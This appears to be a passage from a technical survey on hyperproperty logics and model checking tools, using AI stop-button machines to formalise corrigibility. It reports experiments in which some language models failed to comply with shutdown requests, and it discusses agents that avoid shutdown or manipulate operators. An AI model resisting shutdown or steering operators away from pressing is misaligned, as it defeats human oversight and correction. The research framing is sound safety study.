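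Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran this kind of experiment on language models. They took recorded sessions from two coding benchmarks and from real developers' work, cut each one off at ten sampled positions, added a request to stop, and recorded how a model responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply most often on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of cases. The rate was 1.4% on the developers' sessions and 0.8% on the other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

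One compliant response shows only that the model could stop after that past, but one refusal to stop shows that it would not always do so. The recorded session also need not come from the model under test, so the experiment may use a past that the model would never have produced. A formula that quantifies over the system's own runs would leave out such a past.

The branching-time logic CTL* cannot compare two runs after they separate, so it is not enough when the alternative run must keep agreeing with the actual one. In the stop-button machines, the press and the channel's condition both arise at step 0, so "the same channel condition" is not part of a shared past. If the condition is a single yes-or-no fact, we can avoid a comparison by writing out both cases. But if the channel can fail or recover at every step, there are infinitely many cases, and we need the HyperLTL condition G (deliver_π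 ↔ deliver_π′). We also need a comparison between runs to require that stopping the agent would have left a backup process undisturbed, because the backup must behave as it did in the actual run at every later step.

### Vacuous witnesses

Matched stop joins its conditions on the witness with "and". It is tempting to use an implication instead, because the English sentence contains an "if":

∀π. ∃π′. ((deliver_π ↔ deliver_π′) ∧ press_π′) → X halt_π′

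This formula is almost worthless because an implication is true whenever its premise is false, so any run without a press can serve as π′. K4 is a witness for every run of machine K, including K4 itself. An agent that never halts would also pass, as long as the operator doesn't press the button in some run. Conditions that the witness must meet therefore belong in a conjunction. Implications are safe when their premises concern only the universally chosen runs, since the choice of witness cannot make those premises false.

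Guaranteed stop can also hold vacuously. If we delete K1 and K2 from machine K, no run has a press, so every run with a press halts. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that avoids shutdown in this way. Its programmers hard-coded it to shut down on instruction, but the human can give the instruction only in certain "button states". In one run out of twenty, an error in the agent's reward function leads to a loss of 50 for the human. If there is a route around the button state, the faulty agent takes it. The agent obeys every shutdown instruction it receives, but no human policy has a positive expected reward.

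To close the gap, we can also require that a press is always possible:

∀π. ∃π′. (press_π ↔ ¬press_π′) ∧ (deliver_π ↔ deliver_π′) ∧ (press_π → X halt_π)

Of the three machines, only H satisfies this formula. The implication causes no problem because its premise is about π. The formula appeared earlier as an example of a property that is neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness.

A machine that always halts satisfies every formula in this section so far. We can exclude it by also requiring ∀π. ¬press_π → G ¬halt_π, so that the agent keeps working when nobody presses. K and N satisfy this, but H fails because of H4. So none of the three machines meets both requirements.

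### Corrigibility as a target

Nobody appears to have published a formalisation of corrigibility in a hyperlogic, so the stop-button formulas are only illustrations. AI researchers describe corrigibility in other terms, some of which are much harder to express as relations between runs.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair or report broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. Their mathematical conditions apply to the agent's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. The function must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, but no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

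Their simplest proposal gives the agent one utility function if nobody presses the button and another, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent gains by using resources to make a press less likely. If the reward is too high, the agent gains by making a press more likely.

A set of runs does not contain these incentives. Soares and colleagues point out that not every costly action that makes a press less likely is manipulative. One agent may take extra care to make a subagent corrigible, which may convince the programmers that they need not press. Another agent may deceive them. In a model that records only actions and presses, both agents produce a costly action followed by no press, so no formula about runs can distinguish their motives. Incentives do not determine behaviour either. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019)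 notes that an agent that provably meets six such conditions may still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, propose a definition based on behaviour, shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- Obedience: if we force the human's request to be "shut down", the agent shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has lower expected utility for the human than shutting it down.
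- Caution: shutting the agent down never leaves the human with negative expected utility. This stops an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.

The three conditions together provably guarantee non-negative expected utility for the human. The definition applies to an agent and a particular human together, since vigilance depends on both.

Obedience resembles matched stop. In Carey and Everitt's model, a set of background variables contains all the randomness, so fixing their values and the request leaves only one possible run. For each setting of the background, the agent must shut down in the run where the request is forced. Since there is only one such run, "could shut down" and "would shut down" are equivalent. Machine N passes matched stop just because the formula matches only the channel. If we treated N's hidden choice between halting and working as a background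 variable and matched it too, N would fail.

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, obedience on distribution, which requires a request without a shutdown to have probability zero. It corresponds to guaranteed stop, apart from events that are possible but have probability zero, and it too holds vacuously if the human never makes a request. Full obedience avoids this because the intervention forces a request even where the human would never make one. A HyperLTL quantifier ranges only over the system's own runs, so it cannot force a request, and the modeller must make the press a free input.

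Vigilance and caution compare expected utilities, which HyperLTL cannot express. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are independent, so a corrigible agent may still do harm on average. Nayebi's design gives the agent five separate objectives. The first is to wait for the human, and the second is to keep the off switch working. The switch works in a state if waiting and then receiving an "off" reply leads to shutdown. This requirement again has the same past and a different act, so a branching-time formula can express it.

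We can turn "does not prevent the press" into a relation between runs if we settle for possibilities. Suppose the operator can press at any step, and let *act* record what the agent does. One version is

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. ((act_π ↔ act_π″) W (press_π ∨ press_π″)) ∧ G (press_π′ ↔ press_π″)

Some run must combine the agent's actions in π, up to the first press, with the presses in π′. The formula has the same shape as generalized noninterference. An agent that disables the button violates it, because no run combines disabling the button with a later press. But an agent that only makes a press unlikely still satisfies it. As Thorstad explains, preventing a press in Thornley's model means lowering its probability, possibly to a value above zero. The formula also misses persuasion if the model lets the operator press or not press after any conversation.

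| Clause | What it concerns | How to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Halts when asked | Behaviour | Guaranteed stop, with a requirement that a press is always possible |
| Leaves the operator able to press | Behaviour | Branching-time formula, or the for-all-exists formula above |
| Repairs a broken button or reports it | Behaviour | Trace property: G (broken → F (repaired ∨ reported)) |
| Builds only subagents that also stop | Behaviour | Let *halt* be true only when all subagents have stopped too |
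| Otherwise pursues its goals competently | Behaviour and its quality | "Keeps working" is a trace property, but "competently" needs a measure of performance |
| Vigilance and caution | Expected utility | Needs probabilities and utilities |
| Has no incentive to prevent or cause a press | Incentives | No direct translation |
| Does not try to manipulate or deceive | Intent | No direct translation |

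Even "halts when asked" leaves several choices open. Thorstad requires obedience only in specified circumstances, which a formula can state as an extra premise about π. The deadline is another choice. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition that lets an agent resist shutdown for a while, as long as it shuts down later. In LTL, this replaces X halt with F halt, which no finite record of a run can refute. But Biyani and colleagues count a request to postpone as non-compliance.

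The modeller must also decide which messages count as a press. Biyani and colleagues planted stop requests in files and query results that models read during their tasks, and gave the models no way to check signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. If *press* covers any text that looks like a stop request, Gemini was the more obedient model. If it covers only requests from an authorised person, those 26 stops were needless halts, like run H4.

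## Checking a finished system exactly

Black-box testing can neither confirm nor refute generalized noninterference, but an algorithm can decide it given a complete model of a finite system. The standard algorithm, which Finkbeiner surveys, uses Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite state machine that reads an infinite sequence and may have several possible next states, or none, at each step. It accepts the sequence if at least one path through its states visits an accepting state infinitely often.

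### The procedure on machine K

The algorithm removes the quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost. Matched stop has two:

∀π. ∃π′. (deliver_π ↔ deliver_π′) ∧ press_π′ ∧ X halt_π′

The first step is to translate the part after the quantifiers into an automaton. The automaton reads two runs at once, so each letter pairs the facts of π with the facts of π′ at the same step. Three states are enough. The automaton moves from q₀ to q₁ if *deliver* has the same value in both runs and *press* is true in π′. It moves from q₁ to q₂ if *halt* is true in π′. q₂ is accepting and loops on every letter. If a condition fails, the path ends there.

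The second step removes ∃π′. We build an automaton B that reads only π and produces π′ itself by walking through machine K at the same time. A state of B pairs a state of K with one of q₀, q₁ and q₂. Whenever K has several possible next states, so does B, and this is how B "guesses" the witness run. Only 7 of the 18 pairs are reachable, and the outcome depends on where π′ starts:

| Start of π′ in K | Condition on π | What follows |
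|---|---|---|
| press, deliver | *deliver* true at step 0 | K halts, so B reaches q₂ and accepts |
| press, drop | *deliver* false at step 0 | K works, so the path ends at q₁ |
| no press, deliver | none possible | the path ends at q₀ |
| no press, drop | none possible | the path ends at q₀ |

B therefore accepts exactly the sequences in which *deliver* is true at step 0. These are the sequences for which K contains a witness.

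The third step handles ∀π. Every run has a witness if and only if no run lacks one, so we complement B by building an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences B rejects. Here, these are the sequences in which *deliver* is false at step 0. Many of them are not runs of K, so we take the product with K again, this time to produce π. This leaves K2 and K4.

The last step is to test whether the final automaton accepts at least one sequence. If it accepts none, the formula holds. The test is an ordinary graph search, because a Büchi automaton that accepts at least one sequence accepts one that has a finite beginning followed by a loop repeated forever. For K, the search can return the counterexample K4, which enters the working state after step 0 and stays there forever.

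On machine H, only the second row of the table changes. A press with a dropping channel now leads to the halted state, so B accepts every sequence. Its complement accepts nothing, so the formula holds.

### Several copies side by side

Formulas with only universal quantifiers don't need the complement. For example, the negation of observational determinism holds on machine N if two runs of N have the same inputs and different outputs. We negate the body by putting "not" in front of the LTL formula before translating it. Both quantifiers are then existential, so we take the product with two copies of N and search for an accepted sequence. The search finds N1 and N2.

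This amounts to running several copies of the system side by side as one larger system, a construction called self-composition. The comparison between runs becomes an ordinary requirement on single runs of the larger system, which existing model checkers can check. N has four states, so two copies have at most 16 combined states. In general, *k* copies of a system with *n* states have at most *n*ᵏ.

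The tool MCHyper does this for hardware circuits. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) report in *AutoHyper* that it can handle circuits with thousands of latches. A latch stores one bit, so a circuit with a thousand latches has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and MCHyper never lists them individually.

Self-composition alone cannot check a for-all-exists formula. Two copies of K contain all pairs of runs. An ordinary requirement can require every pair to match, or we can ask whether some pair does. Matched stop requires at least one match for each choice of the first run, which is between the two in strength.

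### What each alternation costs

K's automaton B was easy to complement because it is deterministic once we delete the dead ends. In general, B can have several paths for the same sequence, and it accepts if any one of them succeeds, so the complement has to check that all of them fail. It does this by tracking the set of all states that B could be in. An automaton with *n* states has 2ⁿ such sets, and Büchi automata need some further bookkeeping.

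B contains the system, so the system's size is in the exponent. With 100 system states and a three-state body, B can have 300 states, and there are 2³⁰⁰ sets of them. If the formula switches between universal and existential quantifiers a second time, the algorithm must complement an automaton that may already be that large. Each switch, called an alternation, therefore adds an exponential.

*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) compares how hard it is to check systems of different shapes. Its table shows how the difficulty grows with the size of the system when the formula is fixed. An acyclic system has no loops except on its final states, and in a tree no two branches rejoin.

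| Quantifiers | Tree | Acyclic | Any finite system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ∀ or only ∃ | L | NL | NL |
| For-all-exists | L | coNP | PSPACE |
| *k* alternations | L | level *k* of the polynomial hierarchy | (*k* − 1)-fold EXPSPACE |

All entries are exact, meaning that each problem is complete for its class. It belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. L and NL allow memory that grows only with the logarithm of the system's size, roughly enough to remember a fixed number of positions in the system. PSPACE allows polynomial memory, and the known algorithms for its hardest problems take exponential time. Clarkson and colleagues proved that HyperLTL model checking is PSPACE-hard in the size of the system. If the formula may grow as well, the for-all-exists case is complete for EXPSPACE, which allows exponential memory.

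For the full logic, the problem is non-elementary. This means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the cost for all formulas. (In HyperATL*, a quantifier that asks for a coalition's strategy can add two exponentials rather than one, according to Beutner and Finkbeiner's bounds.)

The stop-button machines belong in the lower-complexity columns. K is acyclic, and it becomes a tree if we give each starting state its own final state. But unrolling a system into a tree doesn't remove the difficulty, because the tree can be far larger than the original graph. A machine that reads one bit at each of 30 steps can have a small graph, while its tree has over a billion branches.

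### AutoHyper

For years, no practical tool implemented the algorithm for arbitrary formulas. Users had to strengthen a for-all-exists formula into a for-all formula by hand, supply a rule for choosing the witness, or accept a method that might return no verdict. AutoHyper was the first complete model checker for all of HyperLTL.

It can also skip the last complement by checking whether B accepts every run of the system, instead of complementing B and taking the product with the system. This problem, called language inclusion, is just as hard in the worst case. But an inclusion checker can stop at the first run that B rejects, and it can often prove inclusion without building the whole complement.

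Beutner and Finkbeiner used AutoHyper to check GNI on small Boolean programs with a time limit of 60 seconds. With Spot, an automata library, as the inclusion checker, it verified a program with 129 states in 0.99 seconds and one with 291 states in 1.46 seconds. Size did not reliably predict difficulty, since Spot timed out on another program with 225 states, which the checker RABIT verified in 45.2 seconds. The largest system in the study, with 4,941 states, was a model of SNARK, a concurrent data structure with a known bug. AutoHyper found the bug in 96.1 seconds.

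They also tried random formulas with one to four alternations. In theory, each complement should take exponentially more computation than the one before. In the experiment, the amount of computation barely rose from one to the next and sometimes fell, because the intermediate automata stayed much smaller than the worst case allows. Random formulas may be easier than the ones people want to check.

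### Searching to a fixed depth

Bounded model checking gives up completeness in the hope of handling larger systems. It considers only the first *k* steps of each run and translates the problem into a formula about bits. For requirements on single runs, a solver looks for bit values that make the formula true. For-all-exists requirements produce quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), in which some bits are universally quantified and others existentially quantified. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2020) introduced the method for HyperLTL.

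Matched stop on machine K needs only steps 0 and 1. Let p and d stand for *press* and *deliver* in π, and p′ and d′ for the same facts in π′. K halts exactly when both are true, so the formula becomes

∀p, d. ∃p′, d′. (d ↔ d′) ∧ p′ ∧ (p′ ∧ d′)

If d is false, d′ must be false too, and the last part fails. So the QBF is false, and d = false leads back to K2 and K4.

When a requirement extends beyond step *k*, the checker has to make an assumption about the later steps. The requirement holds if the formula is true even under the worst-case assumption, and fails if the formula is false even under the best-case one. Otherwise, the check at that depth is inconclusive. If the programs halt within *k* steps, there are no later steps to make assumptions about, so the checker can determine whether the requirement holds or fails.

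Bounded checking can refute GNI because the checker can use the model to determine which beginnings of length *k* are possible and which are not. Its original form could never confirm GNI, because the matching condition must hold forever and the pessimistic assumption always makes that condition fail. Pacheco describes a later extension that detects loops and can confirm some such invariants, but it has to list the states of the universally quantified system.

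Hsu, Bonakdarpour and Sánchez (2021) turned the method into a tool in *HyperQB*. The user supplies a NuSMV model and a HyperLTL formula, and chooses whether to search for a bug or a witness. Beutner and Finkbeiner compared AutoHyper with this tool, then called HyperQube, at depths already known to be sufficient. On a five-process lock with 996 states, HyperQube refuted one symmetry requirement in 17.3 seconds, while AutoHyper took 282.1. On SNARK, HyperQube took 618 seconds, over six times as long as AutoHyper. Finding a shortest path on a 20 × 20 grid took HyperQube 168.1 seconds and AutoHyper 1.5, and on a 40 × 40 grid HyperQube exceeded the 20-minute limit. HyperQube also gave the wrong verdict in two cases, one of which had made a fair protocol look unfair.

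### OmegaHyper

Pacheco's OmegaHyper, from November 2026, uses AutoHyper's algorithm with smaller automata. For the multithreaded program with a secret PIN and a mask, a full listing of the three-bit version with an arbitrary initial mask has 9,342 states. The PIN never changes during a run, and the choice of thread is free at every step, so OmegaHyper records both as conditions on transitions instead of creating separate states for their values. This leaves 731 states, and merging those that behave alike leaves 606. The product that guesses the witness run has 2,802 states instead of 11,187, and merging reduces it to 1,069. The inclusion checker Kofola then combines the remaining pieces only as needed for its search.

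Pacheco ran six tools on 120 benchmarks from three published collections, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory and limiting each run to 1,000 seconds. OmegaHyper decided 113 benchmarks, including 22 that neither AutoHyper nor a modified version of it could decide. OmegaHyper failed on only one benchmark that either of those two decided.

*Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) provides some of the hardest benchmarks. It models a conference system in which a reviewer should learn nothing about articles assigned only to other reviewers. If the editor always follows the most favourable review of an article, the system satisfies both GNI and a stricter requirement that resembles observational determinism. If the editor may follow any review of that article, the stricter requirement fails but GNI holds. If the editor may follow a review of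 any article in the system, GNI fails too, because a reviewer who sees an article accepted although all its reviews recommended rejection can infer that some other article received a better review.

The table gives times in seconds for some of the benchmarks. State counts cover all the quantified runs together and are rounded to a power of ten. The last column gives the fastest conclusive result among the three bounded tools, including HyperQB and HyperLasso, a newer tool that looks for counterexamples ending in a loop.

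| Benchmark | States | Verdict | AutoHyper | OmegaHyper | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust path, 60 × 60 grid | 10⁷ | holds | 318 | 1.1 | 16 |
| PIN program, 2 bits | 10⁶ | fails | 12 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| PIN program, 4 bits | 10⁹ | fails | none | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Conference GNI, reviews of that article, 2 reviewers, 2 articles | 10¹⁴ | holds | none | 84 | none |
| Conference GNI, reviews of any article, 2 reviewers, 2 articles | 10¹⁵ | fails | none | 729 | 0.5 |
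| Conference GNI, reviews of any article, 3 reviewers, 3 articles | 10²⁸ | fails | none | none | 1.7 |

The largest state count OmegaHyper handled is 10¹⁵, in the fifth row. But GNI quantifies over three runs, so this is only about 100,000 states per run.

Bounded tools are much faster when a short counterexample exists, even in an enormous system. OmegaHyper is better at proving that no counterexample exists. It decided 37 benchmarks that no bounded tool did, and 34 of them required such a proof. Anyone checking a safety requirement would want both kinds of tool, since a bounded search can find violations quickly but only a complete method can rule them out. Together, OmegaHyper and HyperLasso decided every benchmark that any of the six tools decided.

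OmegaHyper failed on seven benchmarks, including three with 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ states that no other tool could solve either. For the conference system with three reviewers and three articles, OmegaHyper ran out of time or memory while listing the states, before checking began. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about formulas with several alternations, since only two of the 120 have more than one.

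### Quantifying without complementing

Another approach uses alternating automata, which can choose between next states, as Büchi automata do, but can also split into parallel branches that must all accept. Complementing them takes little computation, since it essentially swaps "or" and "and". The existential quantifier becomes the hard part, because two parallel branches may guess different values for the same fact.

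*Knowledge Compilation for Quantification in Alternating Automata* (Akshay, Cantarella and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which existentially quantifying a variable in each state of the automaton separately produces the wrong result. The formula G (a ∧ X (¬a ∨ b)) requires *a* to be true at every step, so *b* must be true from step 1 onwards. If we remove *a* from each state separately, *a* can be set to true in one branch and false in the other, and the resulting automaton wrongly accepts every sequence.

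The algorithm looks for pairs of states that can conflict in this way and merges only those. The automaton still grows exponentially, but only in the number of conflicting states, not in its total size. A dual construction handles universal quantifiers, so the algorithm can remove a series of alternating quantifiers without complementing the automaton.

The algorithm works only for safety automata, so it would cover a matching condition with X halt but not one with F halt. Akshay and colleagues report large speed-ups over two existing solvers, but for satisfiability in QPTL, a logic that quantifies over individual facts rather than runs. Whether the gain carries over to HyperLTL model checking is still open. (Game-based checking avoids the complement in a different way, by having a player build the witness step by step.)

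### Programs with unbounded data

All these methods need a finite system, but a program that works with arbitrary integers has infinitely many states. Beutner's tool Forex (2024) handles such programs by reasoning about formulas instead of individual states. A specification consists of a precondition, some universally quantified copies of the program, some existentially quantified copies, and a postcondition. For GNI, the precondition requires two copies to start with the same public input, and the postcondition requires them to end with the same public output. For every execution of the first copy and every secret input to the second, the second must have an execution that satisfies the postcondition.

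When a universal copy picks an arbitrary number, the proof must cover every possible value, whereas one suitable value is enough for an existential copy. The right choice for the existential copy may depend on what happens later, so Forex gives the value a name and doesn't fix it until the end.

Take Beutner's earlier example program, whose output o can be any number from the public input l upwards. The existential copy outputs l + μ₁ on one branch and the larger of μ₂ and l on the other, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the choices left open. The remaining question is whether, for all natural numbers l and o with o ≥ l, there are natural numbers μ₁ and μ₂ such that

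l + μ₁ = o and max(μ₂, l) = o

The values μ₁ = o − l and μ₂ = o work, so GNI holds. Forex passes such questions to an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas about numbers and other data. For programs without loops, the specification holds exactly when the final formula does.

Loops are harder, because the two copies may need different numbers of iterations. In one of Beutner's examples, the first program multiplies x by 4 x times, using the initial value of x as the count. The second can multiply x by 2 twice as many times. Both give the same result, but comparing them directly requires reasoning about 4ˣ and 2²ˣ. Forex instead matches each iteration of the first loop with two of the second. After each round, the two values of x are equal again, and the second loop has twice as many iterations left as the first. These facts are enough for the proof. Forex generates candidate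 facts and iteration counts from expressions in the programs, then checks them.

On ten small for-all-exists problems, Forex took 0.57 to 1.95 seconds. The earlier tool HyPA took 1.79 to 10.1 seconds, even though its users had to supply the facts to track. Forex also solved six of eight problems from another tool, PCSat, in under 3 seconds each, though two of the six required hints from the user. PCSat took 26 to 123 seconds on those six. On four Boolean programs with up to six bits per variable, Forex was orders of magnitude faster than an explicit-state checker, whose running time grew exponentially with the number of bits.

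Forex can prove that a requirement holds but cannot disprove one. If it fails to find a proof, the requirement may be false, or the tool may have guessed the wrong facts about a loop. It also cannot show that a loop in an existential copy terminates, which is why it failed on the other two PCSat problems. Because it fixes the iteration counts for each loop, it cannot handle programs in which the right matching depends on the current data. It failed on three of eleven benchmarks with only universal quantifiers for that reason.

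## Checking by a game, and what foresight adds

Coenen and colleagues avoid the computationally demanding complementation step of the automata-based algorithm by treating a for-all-exists formula as a game. A refuter builds the given run one step at a time, and a verifier answers each step by extending a witness run. If the verifier can always answer in a way that satisfies the matching condition, the formula holds. This takes much less computation, but the verifier has to choose each step of the witness run without knowing how the given run continues, so it can lose even when every run has a witness.

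### The rules

For a formula ∀π. ∃π′. ψ, where ψ is the matching condition, the game needs a deterministic parity automaton for ψ. Like a Büchi automaton, it reads the facts of both runs step by step, but each state has exactly one next state for each letter. Each state also has a number, called a colour, and the automaton accepts if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind.

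Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*, describe a position of the game by four things:

- the current state of the copy of the system that produces π
- the current state of the copy that produces π′
- the current state of the automaton
- the player whose turn it is

In the first round, the refuter picks an initial state for π, and then the verifier picks one for π′. In every later round, the refuter moves the first copy to a successor state, and then the verifier moves the second. The automaton updates its state after reading the facts of each round. The play goes on forever, and the verifier wins if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even, which means the two runs together satisfy ψ. If the formula has several universal or existential quantifiers, each player moves several copies.

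Matched stop requires a witness run that has the same channel condition as the refuter's run and includes a press and a halt. On machine H, the verifier starts its copy with a press and copies the channel condition from the refuter. Both possible starting states lead to a halt, so the verifier wins. On machine K, the refuter wins by starting with a dropping channel. On machine N, the verifier wins by starting with a press and then moving its copy to the halted state. However, the verifier makes all the choices in the witness copy, including the agent's choice between halting and working, so this win shows only that the agent could stop.

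To prove that a winning strategy for the verifier implies the formula, take any run t of the system. Let the refuter play a path that produces t, whatever the verifier does. The verifier's answers form a second path, which produces some run t′. Because the strategy wins every play, t and t′ satisfy ψ, so t′ is a witness for t. Since t was arbitrary, the formula holds. A winning strategy is therefore a Skolem function, meaning a function that picks a witness for each given run, that works step by step.

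The game is small compared with the complement. With 100 system states and a three-state automaton, it has at most 100 × 100 × 3 × 2 = 60,000 positions, whereas the automata-based method may have to track 2³⁰⁰ sets of states. For GNI, which involves three runs, the game grows with the cube of the system's size. Long formulas still take a lot of computation, because the deterministic automaton can be much larger than the formula. Coenen and colleagues show that deciding whether a winning strategy exists is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

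### True formulas that the verifier loses

Consider a system with two states, one where the fact *a* is true and one where it is false. The system can start in either state, and from each it can move to both, so its runs are all possible sequences of truth values for *a*. Coenen and colleagues give this counterexample:

∀π. ∃π′. a_π′ ↔ X a_π

On the witness run, *a* must hold at step 0 if and only if it holds on the given run at step 1. The formula is true because some runs start with *a* and others without it. But the verifier has to choose at step 0, and the refuter can then do the opposite at step 1. If the verifier could see one step ahead, it would win.

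The verifier also loses on the one-time pad, although the pad satisfies GNI. The witness run needs the hidden bit b = x ⊕ y, where x is the secret of π and y is the output of π′. The verifier must choose b at step 0, but the refuter settles x and y only at step 1 and can choose them so that b is wrong. Beutner and Finkbeiner's example program works like the pad, since it decides whether to output the next secret or its opposite before reading the secret. If a machine instead draws a fresh bit in the same step as it reads the secret, the verifier sees x and y before choosing b and wins.

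Coenen and colleagues extended their search to strategies that can see a fixed number of steps ahead, which they say is enough in many practical cases. But no fixed number is enough for the following formula, which Winter and Zimmermann (2025), in *Prophecies all the Way*, use as an example:

∀π. ∃π′. a_π′ ↔ F a_π

The formula requires *a* to hold at step 0 of the witness run if and only if *a* ever holds on the given run. Suppose the verifier can see 1,000 steps ahead, and the refuter shows it 1,000 steps without *a*. The refuter can then win by never playing *a* if the verifier starts with *a*, and by playing *a* at the next opportunity if it starts without *a*. The verifier loses even though the formula is true on the two-state system.

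No program could produce these witness runs from the given run either. If *a* has not occurred so far, the program would have to read the whole infinite run before writing the first step of the witness. An earlier paper by Winter and Zimmermann, *Tracy, Traces, and Transducers* (2024), proves that an algorithm can decide whether a true formula has computable Skolem functions on a given system. If such functions exist, programs with a bounded delay can compute them. So if no bounded lookahead is enough, no program can construct the witnesses as it reads the given runs.

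### Prophecies

In the last example, the verifier needs to know only whether *a* will ever hold on the given run. A prophecy provides this bit of information. The refuter has to announce it, and loses if the announcement turns out to be false.

This takes two changes. First, we add a new fact *p* to the system, which may be true or false at any step regardless of everything else. Each original run now appears with every possible sequence of values for *p*. Second, we require the original matching condition only if *p* is correct at every step:

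∀π. ∃π′. G (p_π ↔ F a_π) → (a_π′ ↔ F a_π)

The refuter builds π, so it chooses the values of *p*. If any of them is wrong, the premise is false and the verifier wins automatically. The verifier can therefore assume these values are correct, and wins by starting with *a* exactly when *p* is true at step 0. The prophecy X a_π works the same way for the earlier formula.

Adding a prophecy does not change whether the formula is true. If the original formula holds, so does the new one, because its conclusion is the original matching condition. Conversely, suppose the new formula holds. Any run of the original system can be extended with the correct values of *p*, which makes the new formula's premise true. The extended run therefore has a witness that satisfies the original matching condition, and removing *p* from this witness gives a run of the original system. So if the verifier wins with the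 help of a prophecy, the original formula is true.

The prophecy may mention only the universally chosen runs. Coenen and colleagues show that if *p* were supposed to predict a_π′, the verifier could wait for the refuter's announcement and then do the opposite on its own run. This would make the premise false, so the verifier would win without matching anything.

For the pad, the single prophecy X (h_π ⊕ o_π′) is enough. It is true if the secret of π and the output of π′ will differ at the next step, and the verifier sets b = 1 exactly in that case. This prophecy concerns two runs jointly. Beutner and Finkbeiner show that joint prophecies are sometimes unavoidable. In the formula

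∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. a_π″ ↔ G (a_π ↔ a_π′)

the verifier has to know at step 0 whether π and π′ will agree forever. The prophecy G (a_π ↔ a_π′) tells it, but no finite set of prophecies about single runs would be enough.

### Why suitable prophecies always exist

Prophecies written in LTL are not always enough. Suppose *b* must hold at step 0 of the witness run exactly if it holds at some even-numbered step of the given run. LTL cannot express "at some even-numbered step" because it cannot count steps in twos, but a finite automaton can do so by alternating between two states. A set of infinite sequences is ω-regular if a Büchi automaton can recognise it. Beutner and Finkbeiner proved that if a finite system satisfies a for-all-exists formula, there is a finite set of ω-regular prophecies with which the verifier wins.

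Their proof constructs the prophecies. It is easiest to follow when the matching condition is a safety property, as it is for GNI. For each automaton state q and each system state s, we add this prophecy:

P(q, s): some run starting in s matches the rest of the given run, if the automaton starts in q.

When the automaton is in state q, the verifier moves to any available state s for which P(q, s) is true. Such a state always exists. At the start, the given run has a witness because the formula is true, so the verifier can pick the witness's first state. Later, if P(q, s) was true when the verifier moved to s, some run from s matches the rest of the given run, and the verifier can move to the next state of that run. A match therefore remains possible after every move. Since a safety property can fail only at some finite step, the verifier wins.

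For the two-state system and the formula ∀π. ∃π′. G (a_π′ ↔ X a_π), the construction gives the expected prophecy. If q is the automaton's initial state and s is the state where *a* is true, P(q, s) is equivalent to X a_π.

For other matching conditions, avoiding a loss is not enough. Suppose the verifier only has to predict the refuter's next step correctly infinitely often:

∀π. ∃π′. G F (a_π′ ↔ X a_π)

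After any wrong guess, it is still possible to guess correctly infinitely often. Every prophecy P(q, s) is therefore always true, so the prophecies don't help the verifier choose, and it may guess wrong forever.

Beutner and Finkbeiner solve this by comparing moves. When a deterministic Büchi automaton can express the matching condition, the new prophecy for a state *s* holds if some matching run through *s* reaches an accepting state at least as soon as any matching run through another available state. If the verifier follows these prophecies, the number of steps to the next accepting state shrinks with every move until the automaton reaches one, and then the process repeats. Prophecies of the form "an accepting state is *n* steps away" would also work, but the verifier would need infinitely many of them. A further extension covers all LTL matching conditions.

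In the safety case, the construction needs at most one prophecy for each pair of an automaton state and a system state. In general, for a fixed formula, the number of prophecies grows at most in proportion to *n* log *n* for a system with *n* states. No constant number is enough for all systems, because Beutner and Finkbeiner found a formula and a series of systems for which the number of prophecies must grow at least logarithmically.

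### Experiments with HyPro

Beutner and Finkbeiner implemented the safety construction in a tool called HyPro. It first checks whether the verifier can win without prophecies, then with one, then with two, and so on. If the verifier loses without prophecies, the result is inconclusive, but if it still loses with the complete set, the formula is false.

Many practical examples needed no prophecies. HyPro verified GNI in 0.1 seconds on a program with 17 states and in 25.3 seconds on one with 129 states. It verified a symmetry requirement on a program with 512 states in 9.6 seconds. When it merged states that behave alike before checking, it could handle systems with up to 55,000 states within a few seconds.

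The examples that did need prophecies were tiny. These are some of them:

| Requirement | System states | Candidate prophecies | Prophecies needed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next step, at every step | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Predict whether two runs always agree | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| GNI for the program that resembles the pad | 7 | 14 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Predict whether *b* holds at an even step | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0.8 |
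| Example designed to need several prophecies | 4 | 16 | 3 | 14.5 |

The tool needed at most three prophecies for each of the nine such examples it verified, although the largest had 42 candidates. This suggests that the verifier usually needs to know little about the future. However, the systems had at most 20 states, and Beutner and Finkbeiner built most of them to illustrate a particular difficulty.

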